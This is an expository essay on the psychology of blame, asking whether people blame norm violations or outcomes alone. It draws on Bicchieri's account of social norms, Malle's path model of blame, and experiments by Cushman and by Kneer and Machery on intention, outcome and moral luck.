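# Norms in moral judgment: why people blame violations and not outcomes alone

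## Norms, outcomes and the different kinds of moral judgment

Moral judgment means judging actions as right or wrong, permitted or forbidden, and people as deserving blame or not. Psychologists mostly take what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a descriptive approach. They study what people consider right and wrong, and leave open whether people are correct. Much of this work concerns norms, which are shared instructions to act or not act in a certain way in a given context. Members of a community expect one another to follow them. Some psychologists think that people organise their moral judgments around norms. On this view, when something bad happens, people base blame not only on the amount of harm but also on whether someone broke a norm, whether that person meant to, and whether they could and should have prevented what happened.

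A man walks his dog through a playground where everyone expects dogs to be on a leash. The story has four versions, depending on whether he follows the rule and whether a child is hurt. With the dog on its leash, either nothing happens or a running child collides with it, falls and breaks her wrist. The same two outcomes are possible with the dog loose.

If people blamed by outcome alone, they would blame the owner whenever the child broke her wrist and never otherwise, whether or not the dog was leashed. If norm violations matter, people should blame the man with the leashed dog little, even though the child is in hospital, and blame the man with the loose dog at least somewhat, even though every child went home unharmed. It would refute the norm view if people saw the leash, agreed that the man took all the care anyone could ask of him, and still blamed him for the broken wrist as much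 as they blame the man who let his dog run loose.

A harder comparison is between a loose dog that hurts nobody and one that hurts a child. The owners did the same thing, but only one was unlucky, which philosophers call moral luck. Many people will feel somewhat inclined to blame the unlucky owner more, and researchers who agree that norms matter can still disagree about why.

### What a norm is

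A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while a prescriptive norm is what people in the group believe one must, may or must not do. The two can easily differ. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri imagines a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Someone who knew only what these people condemned would be bad at predicting whether they pay bribes. Below, "norm" without an adjective means a prescriptive norm, and a norm violation is conduct, or a result of conduct, that departs from one.

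Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, define norms as "standards and instructions that guide people in what they should do". Private goals and habits can guide people too. Voiklis and Malle argue that norms differ because people also take into account that enough members of the community follow the instruction, and that enough of them expect and demand that others follow it, perhaps with sanctions.

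Bicchieri, a philosopher, puts much the same pair of facts inside people's preferences. On her account people do not simply want to follow a social norm. They want to follow it on condition that they hold certain expectations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out as follows:

- *Empirical expectations*: a person believes that a sufficiently large part of the group conforms to the norm in situations of this type.
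- *Normative expectations*: a person believes that a sufficiently large part of the group expects him to conform in such situations, and may also believe that they will sanction him if he does not.

What counts as "sufficiently large" varies from person to person. Brushing one's teeth fails the test, as Bicchieri points out, because she would brush hers whatever others did. A leash rule probably passes, because a dog owner who moves to a town where nobody uses a leash, and nobody minds, will soon stop using one.

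The conditions matter because following a social norm usually means giving something up. Each owner would most like to let his own dog run while everyone else's stays on a leash. But if all the owners do this, every one of them is worse off than if they had all used leashes. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, in which each player does better by breaking the rule, whatever the others do. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the owners' preferences. An owner with the right expectations now most prefers a park where all the dogs are leashed, followed by one where they all run free. He ranks cheating on people who keep to the rule below both, and being the only one with a leash is still the worst result for him. The new game has two stable outcomes, everyone using a leash and nobody using one, and the owners' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. People in such a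 park would resent a loose dog even on a day when no child falls, because they have restrained their own dogs in the belief that its owner would do the same.

Observers cannot identify norms from behaviour alone; they also have to find out what people believe and expect. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. Nobody saw them reciprocate, but a norm of reciprocity explains why they hid the repairs.

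Accounts differ on whether people must follow a norm for it to exist. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) require only that a significant proportion of a group favour a principle and that a significant proportion know this. Suppose that all the owners disapprove of loose dogs but let their own loose anyway. Brennan and colleagues would still find a norm there, but Voiklis and Malle would not, because they require that enough people follow the instruction. Brennan and colleagues think the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, which puts them in a position to praise and blame. Their account is therefore the one most directly linked to blame, though it explains less about why people comply.

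The boundary between moral norms and other social norms is also unresolved, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from legal rules, conventions and moral rules. Legal rules carry formal sanctions, whereas gossip, open censure or ostracism enforces social norms, if anything does. Conventions such as traffic rules rarely conflict with self-interest, since everyone wants to drive on the right once others do. Moral rules differ from social norms because a person may follow them whatever he expects of others. Voiklis and Malle instead propose a continuum. Norms at the moral end are connected by abstract principles and values, while a rule at the conventional end can stand alone and solve a single coordination problem. The continuum suits the study of blame better because many everyday rules fall in the middle. A leash rule, for example, looks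 like a convention but also protects children from injury. However, a finding about one end may not apply to the other, and people may reason differently when they blame someone for a breach of etiquette than for a breach of trust.

### Four classes of moral judgment

Researchers have measured "moral judgment" by asking how bad an act is, whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible, whether the agent should do it, and how much blame the agent deserves. Malle argues in *Moral Judgments* (2021) that these questions prompt different judgments, which he sorts into four classes. The table gives his account of what each class is about and what information people mainly use for it, and adds an example remark from a playground for each.

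| Class | What people judge | Information they mainly use | In the playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour, outcome | "How awful, her wrist is broken." |
| Norm judgment | An intentional action, usually before anyone performs it | The action | "You can't let dogs loose here." |
| Wrongness judgment | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the agent's mental states | "It was wrong to take the leash off." |
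| Blame judgment | A person, for an intentional action or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causality, intentionality, mental states, preventability | "It's his fault that she fell." |

Evaluations need not be moral. In Malle's example, breaking one's own leg is bad, but only breaking someone else's is morally wrong. He cites a study by Linke to show that judgments of badness and wrongness can differ. Participants rated a theft of clothing worth $1,000 as more or less bad depending on whether their mother, a classmate or a foreigner had committed it, but they rated it equally wrong in all three cases.

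Norm judgments include what moral psychologists call permissibility judgments, which classify an act as allowed, required or forbidden. People mostly treat these as all-or-nothing. In a corpus of a billion words of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in categorical ones, whereas for "permissible" and similar words the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

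A wrongness judgment is a judgment that an act was morally wrong, and people usually make it about intentional acts. Of 100 randomly drawn uses of "morally wrong" in the same corpus, only one arguably referred to something unintentional. People also consider the agent's reasons. They judge it wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

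Blame is moral criticism of a person that comes in degrees, and it extends to outcomes the person did not intend. For these outcomes, Malle gives a central place to preventability, which covers both whether the agent *could* have prevented the outcome and whether he *should* have. The first depends on what he could foresee and physically do, and the second depends on his obligations. The man with the leashed dog could have prevented the broken wrist by staying at home, but nobody thinks he should have.

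The table lists outcome as information for evaluations and blame, but not for norm judgments or wrongness. An experimenter who asks "how wrong was it?" may therefore find a smaller effect of harm than one who asks "how much blame does he deserve?", even with the same story and participants. Consequences can still affect norm judgments, however. Malle and colleagues used a version of the trolley dilemma, in which a person can switch a runaway train away from several people and onto a track where it will kill one. Participants mostly cited good or bad consequences when explaining why switching was or was not permissible, but referred more to norms and the person's state of mind when explaining why it was or was not wrong. People may thus use likely outcomes to decide what the norm is before they ask whether anyone has broken it.

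### Blame and punishment

Punishment is a harm or loss that someone imposes on a person for what he did. Blame and punishment can occur separately. A mother in a playground may blame the owner of a loose dog but say nothing to him, and a town may fine him under a by-law that nobody there takes seriously. Malle does not count punishment as a moral judgment, partly because researchers have used the word for acts as different as recommending a jail sentence, taking money from another player in a laboratory game, mixing chili powder into someone's drink, and shaming a stranger online.

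Blame and punishment are closely related. Several studies that Malle reviews suggest that people recommend punishment because they blame the agent. But researchers often treat questions about blame and punishment as parallel measures, or average the answers. If harm raises the average, they cannot tell whether participants thought worse of the agent or only thought that someone should be punished.

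### Whether people keep these judgments apart

*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) reports that people distinguish less finely between kinds of moral judgment than Malle's work suggests. In the study, 740 people read 15 vignettes, short written stories about a doubtful act. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that each act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and each person was given only one of these words. The averages were 5.81 for wrong, 5.80 for inappropriate, 5.59 for forbidden and 5.45 for blameworthy. The choice of word accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. It made a detectable difference for disgusting acts and for victimless ones such as incest between consenting adults, which people rated less blameworthy than wrong, but not for stories about moral luck. O'Hara and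 colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words, but advised against treating wrongness and blame as interchangeable.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people answer all the differently worded questions about the same dilemmas, in which an agent could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm. Ratings of wrong, blame, impermissible and unacceptable were similar. People answered more harshly when asked whether the agent *should* do it or whether it was the *best action*. Malle's review, contrary to this result, counts "should" among the terms that made no difference. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also varied whether the story described the act as legal. Illegality made people harsher on every question, but the effect on "impermissible" was nearly twice as large as on any other term. They concluded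 that the terms are not interchangeable.

Malle replies that the similar ratings may come from the way researchers asked. Participants in these studies judged acts that someone had already performed, which may have led them to read "permissible" as "not wrong". They also had to use rating scales for judgments that people normally treat as all-or-nothing. His own evidence has a similar weakness. In the trolley study, 65 per cent called switching permissible. If "wrong" meant "impermissible", about 35 per cent should have called switching wrong, but 49 per cent did. However, the people who judged wrongness also knew what the person in the story had chosen, so part of the gap may come from that knowledge rather than from the word.

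Equal averages don't show that two judgments are the same, because the judgments can still respond differently when one detail of a story changes, as permissibility did when the act became illegal. On present evidence, the four classes are a reasonable working distinction, though the boundaries between them are not sharp. They differ more clearly in what affects each judgment than in how high people rate it.

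### A weak claim and a strong claim

The idea that people blame violations and not outcomes alone can mean two things. The weak claim is that people consider blame only after they perceive a norm violation. In Voiklis and Malle's account, an observer of a negative event first asks whether an agent caused it by violating a norm, and goes on to consider the agent's mind and blame only if the answer is yes. The harm itself may then add to the blame. The strong claim is that outcomes matter only as evidence of a violation. The broken wrist might persuade people that the dog was wilder than it looked, or that the owner should have seen the danger, and they would then blame him more for his carelessness and not for the wrist.

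Malle's framework commits him only to the weak claim, since he lists outcome among the things people use when they assign blame. He leans somewhat towards the strong claim when he describes outcome effects (harsher judgments of the same conduct when it happens to turn out worse) as weak and dependent on what people infer about the agent.

To refute the weak claim, a study would have to show that people blame someone whom they do not see as having violated any norm. The strong claim is much easier to refute. It would be enough to show that people blame the unlucky owner of a loose dog more than the lucky one while regarding the two as equally careless. The weak claim could be true even if the strong claim is false.

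A different problem with the weak claim is that a careless reading makes it impossible to refute. Most communities have a norm against injuring children, so an injury can itself count as a violation. If the broken wrist is the violation, then every harm comes with one, and blaming the man with the leashed dog would fit the theory just as well as blaming the other man. To avoid this, researchers have to ask people about the violation and the blame separately, or change the norm while keeping the injury the same. Asking separately is also risky, because someone who has already decided to blame the owner may then find a rule that he broke.

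## How blame is thought to start from a norm violation

If people blame because they see a norm violated, they must already know their community's norms. They also need some way to judge whether someone is to blame for a violation, since in many cases nobody is. Separate theories address these two requirements.

### A psychology for norms

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012; first published in 2006) proposes that humans have two innate mechanisms for dealing with norms. The acquisition mechanism begins to work early in childhood, and people cannot switch it off. It identifies cues that a norm prevails in the surrounding group, infers what the norm demands and passes the result to the implementation mechanism. The implementation mechanism stores the norms, makes people want to comply with them, detects violations and makes people want to punish violators.

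Sripada and Stich call the wish to comply with norms and the wish to punish violators intrinsic, meaning that people want to do these things as ends in themselves. In one study they cite, Haidt and colleagues showed people films of a wrongdoing and offered them several endings. Viewers preferred the endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why he was suffering and was humiliated in public. They rejected an ending in which he felt real remorse and became a better person, although a reformed wrongdoer would be no further danger. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players could pay to reduce the earnings of anonymous strangers whom they would not knowingly meet again, and 84.3 per cent did so at least once. Children who have learned a rule get angry with people who break it, though adults seldom teach them to. Sripada and Stich do not claim that every violation leads to punishment, since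 the wish to punish competes with other motives, such as fear of a fight.

A group needs something like this because norms often require people to act against their own interests, as the leash rule does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people pressure one another to comply, which maintains a community's norms and keeps its social arrangements stable. Sripada and Stich leave aside how the mechanisms evolved, but Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) offer some history in *A Theory of Blame*. Before people settled, they lived in nomadic bands of 25 to 50 with no central ruler, lawmaker or judge. Everyone saw most violations, and members responded with criticism, ridicule or temporary ostracism more than with physical punishment. This picture is an inference about the distant past, based mainly on studies of hunter-gatherers from the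 past hundred years. It suggests why ordinary people, and not only officials, would care who had broken a rule.

Rules vary widely between societies. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid hitting and even insulting people. The Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle conflicts and admire displays of bravado in a fight. A blow that breaks the rules among the Semai may therefore be acceptable among the Yanomamö, even if it causes the same injury. If people blamed by outcome alone, this difference in rules should not affect blame. However, the ethnographies that Sripada and Stich cite describe what each group allows and do not measure how much people blame each other.

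Heyes (2023), citing Sripada and Stich, uses the label "norm psychologists" for researchers who believe that the mental processes behind normative behaviour are specialised and genetically inherited. A theory of blame does not need that belief, because a child who picked up the leash rule through ordinary learning could still blame the owner of a loose dog.

Sripada and Stich list blame alongside anger and condemnation as attitudes that violations typically provoke, but they do not explain how a violation leads to blame. An owner whose leash snaps and an owner who sets his dog on a child have both let a dog run into a child, but hardly anyone would treat the two owners alike.

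### The path model

Malle and colleagues try to supply that step. People routinely make sense of one another by working out who caused something, whether he meant to, and why. The path model holds that they use the same concepts when they blame, and that the answer at each step determines what they consider next:

1. *Event.* The observer detects an event or outcome that violates a norm.
2. *Cause.* The observer considers whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If not, he may feel angry or sad, but he has nobody to blame.
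3. *Intentionality.* If an agent did cause it, the observer judges whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
4. *Reasons, if it was intentional.* Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
5. *Obligation and capacity, if it was unintentional.* The observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether he could have. Blame requires both.

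Even people who do not care about norms can detect violations. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which people with psychopathy could recognise violations and tell different kinds apart. Blame requires more than detecting a violation and identifying who caused it. The norm must also apply to the agent, who must be able to understand norms and control his behaviour. Observers therefore excuse infants and people with certain illnesses.

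According to most theories, people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones. Malle and colleagues add that observers look for the person's reasons when a violation was intentional and for missed chances to prevent it when it was not. In the second case, observers usually decide whether the person had an obligation to prevent the violation before they decide whether the person could have, because they can often infer the obligation from the person's role. For example, everyone knows that drivers must avoid hitting pedestrians, but observers need more information to judge whether a particular driver could have stopped.

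The evidence for the obligation step is limited. Malle and colleagues admit that most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had an obligation, so they don't test what happens without one. One exception is work by Hamilton, who found that people hold those in higher positions to stronger obligations and blame them more when things go wrong.

Observers need not go through the steps one at a time. Someone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday learns at once that he did not do it on purpose and that he had an obligation to remember. Quick blame alone therefore does not refute the model.

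Two responses to the theory question its sequence. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* argues that blame may be an iterative process that runs in both directions and depends on thoughts about what might have happened instead. *The prototype model of blame* (2014) would replace the sequence with a comparison to a template of an intentional agent harming a suffering victim. The first response differs from the theory less than it seems to, because Malle and colleagues also expect information, emotion and judgment to build up in repeated cycles. They regard their sequence as a default that people follow when they still have to find out what happened.

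### One broken wrist, two branches

Suppose a child breaks her wrist on a playground. Children are not supposed to get hurt there, so the event passes the first step. If she tripped over her own shoelace, the process stops at the second step because no other agent was involved, and onlookers may be upset but have nobody to blame.

Suppose that a dog knocked her down. The owner never touched her, but people accept that neglect can be a cause. Malle and colleagues use almost the same case, in which a pit bull roams a park and bites a child, and note that a leash would have prevented the bite. The owner counts as a cause, and the onlookers want to know whether he meant it to happen.

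He may have sent the dog at the girl on purpose. People would blame him most if he did it because her shouting annoyed him, and hardly at all if she was running towards a busy road and he had no other way to stop her. In both cases he did the same thing on purpose and her wrist was broken.

More likely, he never meant the dog to go near her. He still had an obligation, because owners must control their dogs. A visitor who held the gate open and let the dog in also contributed to the accident, but people don't blame him, because nobody expects visitors to watch out for dogs. Whether people blame the owner depends on what he could have done. If he had the dog on a new leash and the clip broke because of a hidden flaw, they don't blame him either. If he took the leash off himself, knowing that the dog chases running children, they blame him more, because he could have foreseen the accident and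 prevented it. They blame him even more if the same thing happened last week and drew complaints, because they expect him to have learned from it.

The first two steps give the same result for the careless owner and for the man whose dog was on its leash when the girl ran into it. The man avoids blame at the obligation step because he followed the leash rule.

Norms therefore play two roles in the model. They make the event count as bad at the start, and for accidents they apply again as obligations. In the playground example, the second role matters more, because a child is injured in every version of the story, so every version passes the first step. The obligation distinguishes the owner who followed the leash rule from the one who did not.

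If the dog runs loose and no child falls, people judge the owner's decision to take off the leash. He did that on purpose, so they weigh his reasons. If the girl breaks her wrist, they can judge him for both the intentional decision and the unintentional injury. Malle and colleagues split events in this way to explain how people judge failed attempts and plans that go wrong. The model's predictions therefore depend on which event the researcher thinks participants had in mind.

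### Blamers need grounds

Norms govern blaming as well as the conduct that people blame. Malle and colleagues point out that blame lowers a person's standing and can do serious damage, so communities expect anyone who expresses it to have warrant, or reasons why this person deserves this much blame. People may call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but Malle and colleagues argue that it would be socially unacceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you ..."

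The facts that the path model already uses are suitable grounds for blame. A mother in the playground can say that the owner took the leash off, or that he knew how the dog behaves around children. If she says only that her daughter's wrist is broken, the owner can ask what he should have done differently, and she needs an answer. This gives people a practical reason not to blame by outcome alone, at least out loud. Malle and colleagues think the need to defend blame affects private judgment too. People who may have to defend their blame must collect and remember the relevant facts, and others can check those facts even if the blamer lies.

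In Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding," participants insisted that an act was wrong but could not say why. This looks like a counterexample, but Malle and colleagues reply that such studies measure judgments of wrongness rather than blame. They cite an experiment by Bucciarelli and colleagues in which people thinking aloud easily explained why one of two agents deserved more blame.

Direct evidence that people demand warrant for blame is harder to find. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle asked participants to rate how acceptable 28 responses to a bad deed were. Blaming someone was among the most acceptable, while attacking, slandering and vilifying were the least. This shows that people prefer blame to abuse, but not that they expect the blamer to have grounds. Malle and colleagues say that psychologists have done very little research on blame as a social act, so they rely mostly on philosophy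 and sociology. The sociological work shows that people often reject criticism and sometimes attack the critic in return, for example for lacking warrant.

The demand is weaker between strangers, who have no relationship to repair and will rarely have to justify themselves. Malle and colleagues describe a driver who screams at another driver, then becomes civil as soon as he sees that it is his neighbour. A later paper, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, lists other conditions under which standards of evidence decline, including when the transgressor has low status or belongs to another group, when the critic is anonymous or has high status, and when the exchange takes place online. The paper treats the social shaping of private blame as a hypothesis.

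Expecting people to give grounds for blame could also make blame less accurate. Someone who complains about an absent offender wants allies, and Malle and colleagues accept that this may tempt her to exaggerate the harm or the motive. Alicke goes further in his culpable control model, arguing that early negative reactions create a desire to blame, which then distorts how people read the evidence. A person who blamed first and looked for a rule afterwards could still offer plausible grounds.

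### Whether the theory could fail

If every bad outcome counts as a norm violation, the first step of the path model excludes nothing. The same difficulty affects the explanation of why worse outcomes bring more blame. Malle and colleagues write that a driver who kills a pedestrian violates a different and more stringent norm than a driver who bumps into one. Robinson and Darley's participants rated the criminal liability of a man who shot and killed his victim at 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 11, but at 8.8 when he only wounded the victim, who then died of an allergy to a drug during treatment. Malle and colleagues suggest that wounding someone violates a less serious norm than killing him. That may be right, but they report no measure of how serious the participants considered either norm. If the two ratings had been equal, they could have explained that just as easily by saying that the man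 tried to kill in both cases.

Sripada and Stich risk a similar circularity, because they characterise norms partly as rules whose violation people punish. In a short restatement of the theory, Stich says that the acquisition mechanism identifies norms whose violation people typically punish. A researcher who identifies norms by watching whom people punish cannot then use those norms to explain the punishment.

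Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing the norm separately from blame, using people who do not know how the story ends. Sripada and Stich warn that "Murder is wrong" is true more or less by definition, because "murder" means a killing that is not permissible, and they advise stating norms in non-moral words wherever possible. "Owners must not be careless" has the same problem. "Owners must keep dogs on a leash inside the fence" is better, because a community might have no such rule. It also describes what owners do without mentioning whether anyone gets hurt.

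Researchers can use Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation to measure the norm. They can ask one group, who have heard nothing about an accident, whether most owners in the town follow the leash rule and whether most people there expect them to. A second group reads about the accident and assigns blame. With the injury held constant, blame should vary with the first group's answers. If people seriously blame an owner for conduct that the first group considered acceptable, and see no violation in it themselves, that is evidence against the weak claim.

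Surveys of this kind may still miss the norms people use to judge. Sripada and Stich suspect that the moral beliefs people state are separate from the norms behind their quick reactions, though they admit that the evidence is slight. People may also store norms as typical examples of forbidden acts rather than as sentences, and compare new cases with those examples. They would then have no exact rule to report.

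Behaviour can serve as a partial check. In Sripada and Stich's theory, the same stored norm makes people want both to comply and to punish violators. Researchers could therefore identify the norm by observing whether owners leash their dogs when nobody is watching, then test separately whether people blame those who violate it. Some owners will use a leash for other reasons, such as fear of losing the dog, so this measure works best together with the survey.

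Circularity is a problem for the first step of the path model and for its account of severity, but the rest of the model could still be shown to be wrong. Malle and colleagues imagine that Jesse mentions at a party how healthy his 80-year-old father is. This makes Gina very sad, because her father has just died at the same age. Jesse spoke on purpose and caused her sadness, but he did not know about her father and could not have prevented her sadness. If people blamed him anyway, they would be ignoring preventability, and the model would be wrong however one described the norm.

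### Blaming the victim

*Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014), a commentary on the theory, raises a case that the path model seems to predict wrongly. A rape has a clear perpetrator, so observers should conclude that the victim did not cause it and, under the path model, should not blame her. Yet many studies find that observers do blame rape victims to some degree, and that they judge victims more harshly and perpetrators more leniently than in crimes such as robbery.

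Niemi and Young suggest that victim blaming may be an exception that the model cannot explain, or that observers may follow the model's path but reach different judgments along it. In the second case, observers decide that the victim partly caused the rape, without intending to, and that she should and could have prevented it. Niemi and Young illustrate this possibility with a student at Patrick Henry College who reported a sexual assault. The dean told her that she was partly responsible "because you put yourself in a compromising situation".

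In Niemi and Young's experiments, participants read the words "George raped Julie because" and predicted whether the next word would be "he" or "she". The vast majority chose "he". Those who chose "she" were more likely to report sexist attitudes and conservative moral values, including a concern for purity. Niemi and Young conclude that ideology may create a desire to blame the victim, which then affects judgments of cause and obligation. They add that researchers still have to work out how these measures relate to blame itself.

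*A Theory of Blame* already accounts for part of this. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently were more likely to see the rape as preventable, and so blamed her more. They also note that people who regard rape as a sexual act rather than a violent one assign the victim a larger part in causing it. In their terms, such people have settled some of the answers before they consider the case. The path model describes how people arrive at blame, not whether the blame is fair, so a judgment can follow every step and still be unjust.

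Victim blaming is a greater problem for the idea that the demand for warrant keeps blame well founded. The dean could give grounds in the right form, naming an action and a duty that the student had supposedly neglected. The college later called it offensive to suggest that victims are responsible. This looks like a community correcting unfounded blame, but the college issued the statement only after the case had drawn wide press attention.

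The objection also shows why researchers need to measure the norm independently, because an observer who wants to blame a victim can always come up with an obligation that she failed to meet. Before mentioning any assault, researchers could ask people whether they believe a woman must not study alone with a male student. If those who do are the ones who later blame the victim, the norm came before the blame, however objectionable the norm is. If others cite the rule only after hearing about the assault, they probably found it to justify blame they had already assigned.

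## Experiments that vary intention and outcome

To test whether people blame by outcome alone, a researcher can change how a story ends, or what the agent had in mind, and keep everything else the same. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) varied both. Cushman wanted to explain why psychologists disagreed about how adults judge harm. Followers of Piaget, who studied moral development in children, usually asked whether someone had behaved badly or wrongly, and concluded that adults care mainly about intentions. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain behaviour, usually asked about blame and punishment, and concluded that adults look first for whoever caused the harm. Cushman thought each group might be right about the question it had asked.

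### Belief, desire and consequence

In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld pieces of metal together with a partner. Three details vary:

- *Desire*: Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, or she only wants to weld the metal.
- *Belief*: she thinks that heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand, or she thinks that the welding will cause no injury.
- *Consequence*: she burns the hand, or her partner happens to let go in time.

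Three details each have two versions, so there are eight stories about Jenny. Cushman varied belief and desire separately because philosophers disagree about what makes an action intentional, and most earlier studies had varied the two together.

Cushman wrote eight sets of this kind, 64 stories in all, with settings such as a carnival and a dentist's office. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories, one from each setting and one for each combination of details. One group of 160 rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. In a second experiment, two more groups of 160 rated whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden and how much the agent should be punished. All the scales ran from 1 to 7. Cushman averaged the ratings for each story, then calculated how much of the variation within a setting each detail explained.

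| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The consequence barely affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. This fits Malle's distinction between wrongness and blame. Even for blame, belief and desire together explained almost three times as much as the consequence did, so people did not blame by outcome alone.

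The percentages are specific to these stories. If Jenny's partner had risked death instead of a burn, the consequence would probably have explained more. Averaging also removes the differences between participants, so every detail appears to explain more than it would in one person's answers.

Belief mattered more than desire for all four judgments. In Cushman's example, a host who serves a cake he believes is poisoned does wrong even if he doesn't want to harm his guest, but a host who only hopes the cake is poisoned, without believing it at all, does not. Participants may have inferred one state of mind from the other, however. Someone who keeps welding when she expects to burn a hand probably doesn't much mind burning it.

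Cushman had not expected these details to affect blame so independently. A bad intention added about as much blame when nobody got hurt as when somebody did. Standard attribution theory predicts that it would add little when nobody got hurt, because the theory holds that people blame someone only if he both caused the harm and meant to. Participants also blamed Jenny slightly more for a burn that she neither wanted nor expected than when she harmed nobody.

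Some participants may have understood "blame" in a purely causal sense, as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. They would then blame Jenny more for a burn. Cushman replies that the consequence had nearly the same effect on punishment, and "punish" has no purely causal meaning.

### Failed attempts

Someone who tries to hurt another person and fails has the same state of mind whether or not the victim later comes to harm in some other way. In his third experiment, Cushman changed the story in which Jenny's partner lets go of the metal. The partner now picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. Participants blamed the agents in these stories much less than they had when nobody was hurt. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame, and belief explained only 25 per cent. Punishment changed in the same direction, though less.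 Wrongness ratings depended on belief almost as before. They were slightly but reliably lower overall, although Cushman later describes them as unchanged.

His fourth experiment gave each person a single story. Brown, a runner, is certain that poppy seeds will kill his rival Smith, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. The seeds do nothing. In one version Smith finishes the salad unharmed, and in the other he dies of an allergic reaction to hazelnuts that were already in it. Participants imagined that they were jurors and chose a prison sentence for Brown. When Smith died, 34.5 per cent gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5 per cent when Smith lived. In a second sample the figures were 45 and 16 per cent.

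People were more likely to let a would-be murderer go free if his intended victim was dead. The result is striking but not very secure. The first sample showed no reliable difference over the whole range of sentences (p = .11, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine). People who chose a prison sentence chose similar ones in both versions. Cushman used only one pair of stories, and the published text says that Brown, not Smith, has the hazelnut allergy. If participants read it in that form, some may have been confused about why Smith died.

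Cushman calls the effect blame blocking and explains it with a two-process model. In one process, people start from a harmful outcome and look for whoever caused it, which contributes to blame and punishment. In the other, they start from an action and examine what the agent believed and wanted. This second process produces judgments of wrongness and permissibility, and it also limits blame and punishment. The two processes compete. When Smith dies, people trace his death to the hazelnuts, and many don't go on to consider what Brown tried to do. When Smith lives, there is no death to trace, so they judge Brown by his state of mind.

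According to Cushman, a single process in which people consider first the cause and then the mind could not produce this pattern, because people would also stop when no harm had occurred. The path model describes such a sequence, but it also lets people judge a failed attempt as an event in its own right. Smith's death is a more noticeable event to start from, and Brown did not cause it. The jurors may therefore have judged two different events by the same process, a possibility that Cushman's data do not rule out.

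### Moral luck

Cushman begins his paper with Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar on a snowy Sunday and drive home drunk. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. Under Massachusetts law as Cushman describes it, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face at least two and a half years in prison.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made moral luck a central problem in ethics. The problem comes from two beliefs that seem plausible. One is that people are responsible only for what they can control. The other is that Peter deserves more blame than Hal, although the only difference between them was beyond their control. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether ordinary people hold the second belief.

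In the main pair of stories, Anna is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the full tub and leaves the room for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In a between-subjects experiment, 196 people each read about one mother. In a within-subjects experiment, 95 others read about both and rated each. The table gives the size of the outcome effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of people in the second experiment who rated the two mothers identically.

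| Judgment | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth, although the difference in permissibility judgments was not statistically significant. Among people who could compare the mothers, most blamed them equally, but more than a third thought the mothers deserved different punishments.

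Kneer and Machery found much the same with a story about a toymaker who buys paint from a company with past lead problems and does not have it tested. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is safe. Among 320 people who read both, 83 per cent blamed the two toymakers equally, and 55 per cent thought they deserved equal punishment. Another 121 people read no story and considered the general case of two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, with different results. About three-quarters thought both were equally to blame, and just over half favoured equal punishment.

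Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophers' puzzle hardly arises, since few people believe that the unlucky agent is more to blame. That is reasonable as a conclusion about what people accept on reflection, but someone who reads in succession about two mothers who behave identically can easily guess the point of the comparison and may want to look consistent. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have the lucky case to compare with the unlucky one, as when a parent sees a loose dog cause a broken wrist at the playground.

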